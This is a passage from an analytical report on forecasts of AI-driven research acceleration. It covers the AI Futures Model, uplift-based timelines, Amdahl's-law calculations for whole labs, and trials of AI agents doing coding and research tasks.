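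Kokotajlo and Lifland report that the two methods "surprisingly converged". But both methods use the same factor of 2.5 from the same eight people, and if they treated diversity the same way, one estimate would be about twice the other. Still, both 90% intervals easily include 12, and Kokotajlo and Lifland never claimed the surveys were scientific.

Their simulation fixes the multipliers at 5 and 25. They say they had no time to model uncertainty about the multipliers, so even their very wide range of arrival dates does not reflect the intervals around these two numbers. The later multipliers also build on the 25. They multiply it by 3.25 squared, or about 10, to get 250, and multiply that by 8 to get 2,000. With the other factors unchanged, halving the 25 would double the time from superhuman researcher to superintelligence. Professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave longer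 estimates for two steps that each take 0.3 years in the simulation. Four of them expected the step from coder to researcher to take a little over half a year, and three expected the next step to take a year.

### How much of the organisation is in these numbers

The step-by-step estimate accounts for organisation mostly in its factor for parallel labour. In that factor, thirty times as many workers produce only three times the progress, which could reflect duplicated effort and coordination time as well as the shortage of chips. No step covers reviewing the extra code, approving runs, evaluating the finished model or deciding who may use it. The compute polls asked people about their own research, so respondents had no reason to think about any of this.

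The interviewees imagined a company where AI had copied everyone, including the managers, code reviewers and safety staff, so they were estimating the effect of something close to whole-lab automation. Kokotajlo and Lifland adjust their estimates upwards and assign the result to an AI that does the best researcher's job. If the other staff are still human when that AI arrives, the company will not match the one the interviewees had in mind. Even if AI has copied all the staff, Forethought warns that maintaining physical infrastructure and meeting outside stakeholders might not be automated immediately.

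The interviewees also gave very different estimates of the gain from better organisation. When the interviewer asked about assigning people and compute to projects more efficiently, one estimated a gain of 5%, another 20%, and another a factor of between 10 and 100, with very wide uncertainty. One researcher expected an AI company to avoid some familiar problems, such as teams pursuing work of doubtful value and executives becoming bottlenecks for information, but guessed that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that happen despite these problems. Another thought the copies might make more work for one another, "all having to review each other's pull requests" (proposed changes to the shared code), until development slowed down.

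The essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* also uses a whole company as its unit, but gets its figure by comparing an ordinary AI company with an imagined slow one. The slow company has about a fiftieth of the working time, fewer and weaker staff, and the same total compute. If it would make about a tenth of the ordinary company's progress, then a similar step up from the ordinary company, to an automated one with 50 times the working time, 50 times the workforce and only world-class staff, should speed up progress at least tenfold. The essay's best guess is about 20-fold.

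That is close to the 25 in AI 2027, but a reader objected that today's methods developed around today's ratio of labour to compute. The slow company does badly partly because it is using methods designed for people with more time. It would do better if the field had developed under the same constraint, with more automated searches and with big training runs spread across more chips so that they finish sooner. On this view, the comparison overstates how much labour itself matters. An automated company would also start with practices that don't suit its new ratio, so it might gain less at first and more once it had reorganised.

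### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the fixed multipliers with a simulation, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It models the automation of coding, then of research taste, and finally how quickly AI improves itself once it has automated all the research.

The model measures progress by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. People and AI divide the tasks between them, and the model combines the results with an elasticity of substitution of about one-third, which means that a surplus of one kind of code does little to make up for a shortage of another. The model then applies a penalty for working in parallel, by default taking the square root, so a hundred times as much coding labour counts as a tenfold speedup.

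Coding labour is then combined with the compute available for experiments to give experiment throughput. Here the elasticity is higher, at about 0.87, but still below one, so no amount of code fully makes up for a lack of chips. Multiplying throughput by research taste gives research effort:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Research effort improves software efficiency, with diminishing returns as good ideas become harder to find. Better software raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

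The forecasters are very uncertain about how much coding alone could speed up research. If the lab had unlimited coding labour and nothing else changed, their 90% interval for its rate of research progress runs from 2 to about 200 times the normal rate. The 2025 forecast's fivefold gain for a superhuman coder is towards the lower end of that interval.

The new model predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's median settings, a superhuman coder arrived in December 2031 instead of January 2027. About two years of that difference came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had effectively assumed that a lab working twice as fast would make progress twice as fast indefinitely, even as improvements became harder to find. Its estimated speedup also rose too steeply between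 the present and the superhuman coder, partly because of a bug. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, counting experiment compute as an input added another, and revised estimates of other parameters accounted for the rest.

The forecast takeoff also became slower. Once AI can do all the research, a takeoff driven by taste alone speeds up only if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. In Lifland's median case, taste improves too slowly for this, so each doubling of AI's research speedup would take about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, successive doublings get faster. These figures leave out growth in compute and further improvements in coding, both of which would speed up takeoff. In his simulations, the chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence within a year was 26%. He raised this to 30% to allow for factors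 outside the model, such as AI improving the design and production of chips.

The model treats organisation as a set of fixed penalties. It applies the same square-root penalty to parallel labour by people and by AI, although one of its developers agreed that ideally the penalties would differ. It sets a lab's research taste to the average of its remaining researchers' taste, so a few senior people who set the direction for everyone get no extra weight. It also leaves out how people delegate coding to AI and review the results, which is where the critics' queue of unread code would form. The same developer said that modelling this step would be more accurate, but that the team had not worked out how to do so in time.

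Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the parallel-labour penalty more weight. A July 2026 report listed on its *Economic impact of AI* page argues that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research and development and labs have millions of virtual researchers.

### Replacing task length with uplift

The December model used AI's time horizon to predict when the automated coder would arrive. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced it. Lifland told AXRP that the measure had two large weaknesses for forecasting the automated coder: nobody knows how sharply the trend will curve upwards, and people disagree wildly about how long a horizon full coding automation requires.

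In April 2026 the AI Futures Project still relied on time horizons to forecast the automated coder. It moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept time horizons growing quickly, and both forecasters shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

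METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had already proposed starting from estimates of uplift instead. Plausible changes to a single parameter, the curvature of the trend, could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR suggested that even rough estimates of uplift might give much tighter ranges. Its model treats coding and research taste as a single skill, so it predicts the coder and researcher milestones but not the takeoff beyond them.

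In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made uplift its preferred basis for forecasting. In the simplest version, it subtracts one from coding uplift and assumes the remainder grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the remainder measures the extra output that AI provides. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that engineers at AI companies currently work about twice as fast with AI, which leaves a remainder of 1. He puts the automated coder at an uplift of 20, or a remainder of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings. At five months per doubling, the milestone would arrive in about 21 months, in spring 2028.

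With this method, the date depends more on the estimate of current uplift than on where the milestone is set. Setting the milestone at 32, the full model's figure, instead of 20 adds less than four months. For current uplift, Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and also uses a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Compared with starting from 2, starting from 1.2, the top of METR's range, would delay the milestone by about a year, and starting from 4 would bring it forward by about eight months.

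The full August model also uses company revenue and time horizons as separate ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, and each forecaster decides how much weight to give each method. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same answer, which made him somewhat more confident. As in 2025, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the settings for all three. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing settings, but concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

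His fourth method was to compare events with the AI 2027 scenario. By August, the group judged that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group's estimates of how much AI speeds up software progress, the quantity that drives takeoff, lagged well behind the other measures, partly because the forecasters now think they set its starting value too high.

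Overall, the August forecasts were slightly earlier than April's. One reader of the update noted that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was less than two and a half years away.

Uplift measures how much faster engineers write code, which leaves the critics' question open. To turn that into progress for the lab, the forecasters still use the same formulas for chips, parallel work and taste, none of which includes a measurement of how a lab passes work from one group to another. Brendan, a co-author of the update, does cite some new evidence about taste. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a new organisation, indicate that Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland now expects AI's taste to improve somewhat faster because of this work. But P-Zero had not published it when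 the update appeared, and much of the research judgement that matters at a lab has no checkable answer.

### Delays the forecasters added

The August update also made very fast takeoffs less likely. Earlier versions applied every software improvement immediately, but many improvements, such as better training methods, help only after a lab trains a new model with them. The AI Futures Project now accounts for this delay by simulating the leading model's training run.

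According to a footnote, the missing retraining time is one example of a delay the forecasters had overlooked, and there may be others. Brendan tried to allow for those directly. He observed that real AI research "has many more steps and interacting stages" than the model does, so in a randomly chosen quarter of his simulations he set the time from automated coder to expert-level AI to at least six months. In many simulations he also capped that period at two, five or ten years, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing chips.

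Of everything in these forecasts, Brendan's six-month minimum comes closest to allowing for the critics' objection, but the allowance is small. It changes nothing in three-quarters of the simulations, and in the rest it lengthens only takeoffs that would otherwise have taken less than six months. He had no data to derive a larger number from. The adjustment doesn't account for a lab that needs two years to reorganise around its AI.

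The condition that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible complicates this further, because it is not always clear which delays inside a lab are technical. A two-month training run is plainly a technical limit. A two-month safety review before a new model may work on its successor could count as a technical limit if nobody can test the model any faster, or as a choice if the lab could safely skip part of it. The condition removes the review from the forecast if it is a choice, but a review that is a technical limit belongs there, and the forecasting model has no term for it beyond Brendan's adjustment.

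## The speedup recalculated with the lab as the unit

Kokotajlo and Lifland derived their multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) from surveys and interviews, then applied it to the progress of a whole lab. If some of the lab's work stays at human speed, the lab gains less than that. Amdahl's law, which Newman invoked against the forecast in 2025, gives the size of the loss. When a share p of the work keeps its old pace and everything else runs 25 times as fast, the lab as a whole runs

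1 / (p + (1 − p)/25)

times as fast.

Imagine a lab that takes 200 working days to get from one model to the next. Ten of those days go to work that AI doesn't speed up, such as a safety committee's meetings, a board's decision on release and a negotiation with the cloud company. AI does the other 190 days' work in 7.6 days. The whole cycle now takes 17.6 days, which is about 11 times as fast as before, and the ten days that AI doesn't speed up make up more than half of it.

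The table repeats the calculation for other shares. All its figures are illustrative arithmetic, not any forecaster's estimates.

| Share at human speed | Days at human speed | Days for the rest | Speedup of the lab | Years from SAR to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 25 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 2 | 7.9 | 20 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 10 | 7.6 | 11 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 20 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 40 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

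The last column is the 19 years that people alone would need for this step, in Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate, divided by the lab's speedup. This assumes a constant speedup, but in their model the multiplier climbs exponentially from 25 to 250 during the step, which shortens the median wait to about 0.3 years. If the automated work speeds up in the same way but a tenth of the work stays at human speed, the step takes about 2.2 years, roughly seven times as long as they forecast. The human-speed work takes 1.9 of those years, so even a much better AI could save only a few more months.

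A fixed share of work done at human speed slows progress even more over the whole progression from superhuman coder to superintelligence, which would take people alone about 118 years. If 1% of the work stays at human speed, that part alone takes 1.2 years, already longer than the median takeoff in the forecast. At 5%, it takes almost six years. A lab with 5% of its work at human speed can never run more than 20 times as fast as it did without AI, so raising the multiplier on the rest from 25 to 2,000 would less than double its speed.

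These figures assume that every unit of progress needs the same amount of slow work, all the way to superintelligence. That is a strong assumption, because AI could learn to do some of the slow work, and the lab could find ways to need less of it or skip it. The calculation is most useful for showing how small a share of slow work is enough to matter. If only about 1% of the work stayed slow, a one-year takeoff would take two years.

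### Automating one function at a time

Suppose the lab's work consists of ten functions, such as preparing data, coding, choosing experiments, evaluation and release. Each takes a tenth of the time and has to finish before the next begins. AI takes over one function after another and makes each 25 times as fast. Amdahl's law then gives the following illustrative speedups.

| Functions automated | Speedup of the lab |
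|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 25 |

Automating half of the ten functions doesn't quite double the lab's speed, but automating the last one more than triples it. In AI 2027, the first milestone covers only coding and already brings a multiplier of 5. The ten-function lab would have to automate more than eight functions to go that fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland would answer that fast coding also changes how a lab uses its chips, which a fixed sequence of functions leaves out.

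The early speedups matter because they bring the later milestones closer. Suppose automating each of the ten functions takes a year's worth of unaided human progress. With the speedups in the table, the lab automates the first five functions in 4 years and the other five in 1.6, so it finishes after about 5.7 years. If its speed instead rose exponentially from 1 to 25 over the same ten years' worth of progress, it would finish after 3 years.

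Six months before full automation, the lab with ten functions runs 3 times as fast as it would without AI, and the smooth one runs 5 times as fast. With one month left, the speeds are about 7 and 15 times, and both labs then reach 25 times. These figures are illustrative too, but they show that treating the lab as the unit can make takeoff both later and steeper. A government or safety team that watched only the lab's overall pace would see little acceleration for years and then have less time to respond.

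The final jump could be even larger, because AI keeps improving at the functions it already performs. If it does nine of them at 100 times human speed, the lab runs only about 9 times as fast. Automating the last function at the same speed would raise that to 100.

The jump would be less abrupt if AI sped up the last function gradually. Doubling that function's speed raises the lab's speedup from 7.4 to about 12, and making it five times as fast raises the speedup to 18. Skills usually improve gradually, but authority can change hands in a day, since a company that reserves release decisions for a committee could abolish the committee at its next meeting.

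Greenblatt, replying to Newman in 2025, expected full automation to arrive in all areas at around the same time, leaving aside vision and physical tasks. If he is right, the lab would pass quickly through the stages in which AI does seven or eight out of ten functions. Takeoff would then be steep but not much delayed.

Amdahl's law may overstate the early gains. Labs prepare data for the next model while they evaluate the last one, so all ten functions run at once and the slowest one limits how fast the lab produces models. If nine functions become 25 times as fast while the tenth keeps the same staff and speed, the lab produces models no faster than before. To get the 7.4-fold speedup, it has to move staff from the nine automated functions to the tenth, and they have to be able to do the work there. A lab that couldn't move anyone would see almost no acceleration until the last function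 was automated.

A similar pattern can appear inside the algorithms themselves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a training process with two necessary parts whose compute costs add up. AI helps researchers to improve only one of them. If the efficiencies of the parts are A₁ and A₂, the overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

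If both parts start with equal costs, making one 25 times as efficient makes the whole process 1.9 times as efficient, the same result as for five functions out of ten. Cunningham and his co-authors expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI also begins to help with the other part.

Some parts may also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs a model's calculations on the chips already gets half of what the hardware can deliver, no AI can more than double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

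### How far one kind of work can replace another

Amdahl's law leaves no way to make up for the slow work with more of the fast work. Labs often have one. Automated tests can partly replace a person who reads the code, and a cheap simulation can partly replace an expensive experiment. The elasticity of substitution, which the AI Futures Model also uses, measures how well this works. In a 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR uses a standard formula with a constant elasticity:

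U = [b × g^(s−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(s−1))

Here U is the overall uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the value of what somebody produces in the same working time. Before AI, a share b of that time went to the kind of work that AI accelerates. AI makes an hour of that work g times as productive and doesn't help with the remaining share, 1 − b. The elasticity is s. The formula is undefined at s = 1, but U approaches g^b as s approaches 1. The formula holds if people always move their time to wherever it is worth most.

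The next table applies the formula with g = 25. The last column gives the share of their time that people would still spend on the accelerated work if it had taken half their time before. These figures are also illustrative calculations.

| Elasticity s | Uplift if AI accelerates half the work | Uplift if AI accelerates nine-tenths | Time still spent on the accelerated half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 4% |
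| 0.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 17% |
| 1 | 5 | 18 | 50% |
| 2 | 13 | 23 | 96% |

At zero elasticity the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, with p equal to 1 − b. A higher elasticity raises the uplift most when AI accelerates only part of the work. With half the work accelerated, the uplift ranges from 1.9 to 13 depending on the elasticity, so a forecaster who knew exactly what AI could do would still be uncertain by a factor of seven.

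Elasticity also determines whether the uplift has a limit. If AI did half the work infinitely fast, the uplift would be limited to 2 with an elasticity of 0 and to 4 with an elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no limit, because enough of the fast work can make up for any shortage of the slow work.

The formula produces the smooth rise in the earlier comparison when the elasticity is 1. At that elasticity, if AI takes over ten equal functions one after another, each one multiplies the lab's speed by about 1.4, and the speed rises exponentially to 25 times its starting level. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same exponential shape between milestones. Whether takeoff is smooth or late and steep therefore depends largely on how well the lab can substitute what it has in abundance for what it lacks.

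They estimate that the superhuman coder would bring a hundredfold gain in coding but only a fivefold gain for the lab, which suggests that they expect less substitution than that. If coding and the work around it were half of the total, the formula would give a fivefold speedup for the lab at an elasticity of about 0.7 and a tenfold speedup at an elasticity of 1.

Kwa applies the formula to Anthropic's published figures on code output and finds them incompatible with an elasticity of zero. His calculation concerns people who divide their own time between coding and other work, so a researcher who finishes coding early can spend the rest of the day thinking about results. A whole lab is probably less flexible. It can retrain some of its engineers as evaluators, but it can't turn spare engineering time into a regulator's approval or another month of patient data. The elasticity between a lab's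 functions, which nobody has measured, may therefore be lower than the elasticity between a researcher's tasks.

### Ways around a bottleneck

Kokotajlo and Lifland respond to Amdahl's law by arguing that choosing better experiments can offset slow execution. This amounts to another multiplier. In their argument, if experiments become N times as valuable, progress becomes N times as fast, regardless of the rest of the process.

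The lab that runs 7.4 times as fast because a tenth of its work stays at human speed would need experiments 3.4 times as valuable to get back to a 25-fold speedup. That improvement isn't absurd, since Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of friends gave a factor of 3.25 for research taste alone. But the 25-fold speedup is already based on every AI researcher being as good as the best human. The extra factor of 3.4 has to come from taste beyond that level, which AI acquires only on the way to the next milestone.

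Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI eventually to be at least a thousand times better than the best people at selecting experiments. They infer this from how much human researchers differ and from seeing no sign that the best are close to a limit. Greenblatt likewise thought that much better taste and flawless implementation could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. Both claims extrapolate far beyond the human range. In a later essay, *When Decades Become Days*, Newman works out how such gains could combine to produce the 2,500-fold speedup he gives for the end of the scenario. AI would choose experiments 10 times as well, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid the bugs that spoil half of them, and run each on a twenty-fifth of the compute. Newman thinks any one of these would be a remarkable achievement.

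Better choices also save less time on delays that grow with the size of the improvement. A lab that makes three years' worth of progress between two releases needs fewer safety reviews, but each review must cover a model that differs far more from its predecessor.

Another reply is that AI researchers think faster than people. In the comments under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman imagined AI research as 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. In his example, AI is vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at 40, but no better than people at the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so the lab can't run more than 100 times as fast. Greenblatt objected that the AI researchers in the scenario think 30 times as fast as people. If they are only as good as people at the last 10 activities, they still do them 30 times as fast, and the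 limit rises from 100 to 3,000.

This answer works for activities that consist of thinking and that AI does competently. Newman had in mind activities that AI does so poorly that speed and numbers don't help, as when it chooses experiments very fast but badly. A superhuman researcher by definition has no such weaknesses in research, so his objection applies to the years before that milestone. Greenblatt accepted that the environment could still limit the speedup, for example if the lab could run only one experiment.

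Another participant in the discussion applied Amdahl's law to human research, suggesting that it may be slow because people are bad at one crucial activity. If AI is 100 times better at that activity and half as good at some of the others, it might do in 2 years what takes people 100. Newman replied that no single activity holds back human research that much, and he asked for an example of one that does. The participant's argument still has some force, because the shares in an Amdahl calculation come from how people spend their time, and AI might spend its time quite differently.

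The lab could also put its spare labour into whatever is slowing it down. Greenblatt thought this would often work. With thousands of extra AI workers, a lab could write more tests to shorten a review or analyse every experiment in more depth. The formula above accounts for this when the elasticity is above zero.

Adding labour does eventually stop helping. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two teams doing the same research make only one discovery. More researchers help only if the lab can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. He compares this to doubling a factory's productivity, which no number of today's engineers could do in ten minutes because they would need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements.

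In Trammell's model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for coordinating them, such as Anthropic's system for running AI agents as a team. If coordination improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the usual forecast of an intelligence explosion stands. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't keep raising it.

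Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly. This could sharply increase the number of researchers a lab can use at once, though not without limit. He says hardly anyone has studied how fast AI's ability to coordinate improves. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined research problem for a fixed period, to see at what group size additional agents mostly repeat one another's work.

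### The limits that remain

Some limits remain despite these replies. Experiments take time even when the lab has plenty of chips, because many computations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes faster chips or better methods. Choosing better experiments reduces how many the lab needs, but the lab still has to wait for each result before building on it.

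Compute is also limited, and extra researchers compete for it. Cunningham and colleagues add that some algorithmic improvements may work only in larger training runs. If so, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could discover methods that the lab can't yet use. The lab might respond by looking for methods that suit small training runs, as university researchers already do.

People outside the lab don't speed up when the lab does. *When Decades Become Days* gives the example of the self-driving car company Waymo, whose idle cars started honking at one another when many of them gathered at night in a rented San Francisco parking lot next to two apartment buildings. The company discovered this problem only by using the cars at scale. AI 2027 leaves little time for this kind of discovery, or for biologists and business people to help train AI in their fields. How much this slows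 an AI lab depends on what the lab is trying to improve, since better coding may need little outside help and better medical advice may need a lot.

Governments and neighbours can also refuse to allow new data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such refusals affect takeoff only if the lab needs more chips to keep going, which the original forecast assumed it would not.

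The last limit is authority. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between research that AI could do alone, at least as well as people and at the same cost, and research that people have actually handed over to it. Because of regulation or slow adoption, people can still do much of the work in a lab where AI could do it alone. A thousand more AI researchers can prepare a better case for releasing a model, but the release still has to wait for a committee to meet.

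### Counting compute only once

Putting all of these limits into p would count scarce compute twice, because the figure of 25 already accounts for it. In one of the estimates behind that figure, researchers who think 30 times as fast make progress only about 7 times as fast because compute is scarce.

Suppose a critic finds that a lab spends 10% of its time waiting for chips and 2% waiting for approvals. Only the wait for approvals belongs in p. With p at 2%, the lab runs about 17 times as fast. If the critic uses 12%, the speedup falls to 6.4, mostly because that counts the chip shortage twice.

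A rule of thumb from Greenblatt, which Kwa uses, could lead to the same mistake. Under this rule, the speedup of AI research equals the speedup of labour to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute to the power of 0.45. With no extra compute, researchers must be 3.5 times as productive for a lab's research to go twice as fast. The 25 is already a speedup of research rather than labour, so it would be wrong to apply the rule to it and get 5.9.

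Experiment time is harder to assign. The survey behind the cut from 30 to 7 asked researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their compute. They could have answered that they would run smaller experiments and still get results by the next morning. But to a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast, even a small experiment seems to take 30 times as long. The survey therefore probably measures the shortage of chips better than it measures the wait for results, and some of the wait may belong in p.

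Outside parties and authority belong there more clearly, since neither the compute polls nor the list of gains from faster coding included them. They may take up only a small part of a lab's time today, but even 2% would reduce the lab's speedup from 25 to 17. A lab that now spends four days out of 200 deciding on a release might well want longer to examine a much more capable model.

### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

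Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research the whole lab does each time its AI improves, rather than estimating each function separately. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI can keep speeding up progress without growth in outside inputs such as people and training compute. A lab can meet this condition without full automation, and a fully automated lab may still fail to meet it if new ideas become harder to find faster than the AI improves.

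Their condition is that the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a lab needs to reach a given level of ability. Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments into one quantity, so it accounts for shortages of chips as well as people.

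Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In past models, tripling training compute has added about 7 points. They assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same, so one more point requires about 15% more efficiency.

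A return of 1 means that research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. Each additional point must therefore make the lab's research at least 15% more productive, or the acceleration fades. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by at least 15%.

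The actual gain appears to be smaller than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Going from no uplift to fourfold over 16 points is a gain of about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the uplift over those 16 points would have been about ninefold.

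Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also describes people's work with AI, while the condition concerns all research effort, including compute. If labour counts for as much as it does in Greenblatt's rule, the 9% falls to about 5%. The 5% is an illustrative calculation that doesn't appear in the paper.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration "very rough", and its result depends heavily on which published estimate they use. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an Epoch AI estimate of a tenfold annual improvement when every stage of training is included. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the paper's own 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI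 reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, though nobody outside the company knows how large that share has become.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the uplift rose to 2 over the first 12 points and from 2 to 4 over the last 4. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last 4 points would have added 19%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

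An early measurement of the speedup could be misleading for the lab with ten functions. Automating the first function makes the lab about 11% faster, automating the ninth makes it a further 70% faster, and automating the tenth makes it a further 240% faster. If AI gained a few points of capability between one function and the next, the lab would fail the test for years and then pass it by a wide margin.

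## Trials of AI agents on tasks, projects and simulated companies

The speedups calculated so far depend on which of a lab's functions AI can take over. Trials of AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps alone) give some evidence about which functions those are. The trials range in size from a single task, with people doing everything else, to a small shop run by AI under an AI manager.

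### Single tasks

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI tools speed up programmers on their ordinary work. Most earlier studies had found that they do, but *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) notes that much of that evidence came from synthetic tasks. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, the trial had sixteen experienced developers, each working on their own mature open-source project. METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task.

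Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, notes that they thought AI was speeding them up. The models they used are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of current models. The misjudgement matters more, because forecasters still rely partly on surveys in which lab staff estimate how much AI increases their own productivity.

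METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Taking 4% less time means working about 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound on current coding uplift.

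METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason, and one avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The trial therefore left out developers and tasks that stood to gain the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

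METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates but calls the data very weak evidence of how large. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) explores how much speedup the selection could hide. With assumptions that deliberately favour high speedups, it gets an average of about 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's data. Even 20% is far below the doubling that Kokotajlo assumes for engineers at AI companies, though his estimate is for August 2026, when those engineers had much better models.

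In both trials a person chose the task, knew the project and decided when the work was good enough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the AI works alone towards a fixed goal. Each new model receives code for training a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

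For the code to become 52 times as fast, it must have started at less than 2% of the speed it could reach. Labs have already put a lot of work into the code for their biggest training runs, so that code probably has much less room for improvement. In the test, the model also doesn't have to decide whether speed is the right goal or get another team to adopt the new code.

### Whole research projects

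A research project leaves many more decisions to the agent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. Researchers who had written the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, credits for renting chips, its own virtual computer and web access.

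The agents did all the research engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the trial, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewing authors rejected both papers, although they were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

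For one question, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when incoming data had changed in a way that made the model less accurate, and it had to exploit something specific to these models. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did no better than ordinary methods, and concluded that no internal signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent then proposed an alarm based only on the model's outputs. Nguyen thought it either repeated one published method or used a fraction of another. The alarm also performed much worse on real data than on the artificial changes the agent had mostly tested. Nguyen gave the paper 1 out of 6.

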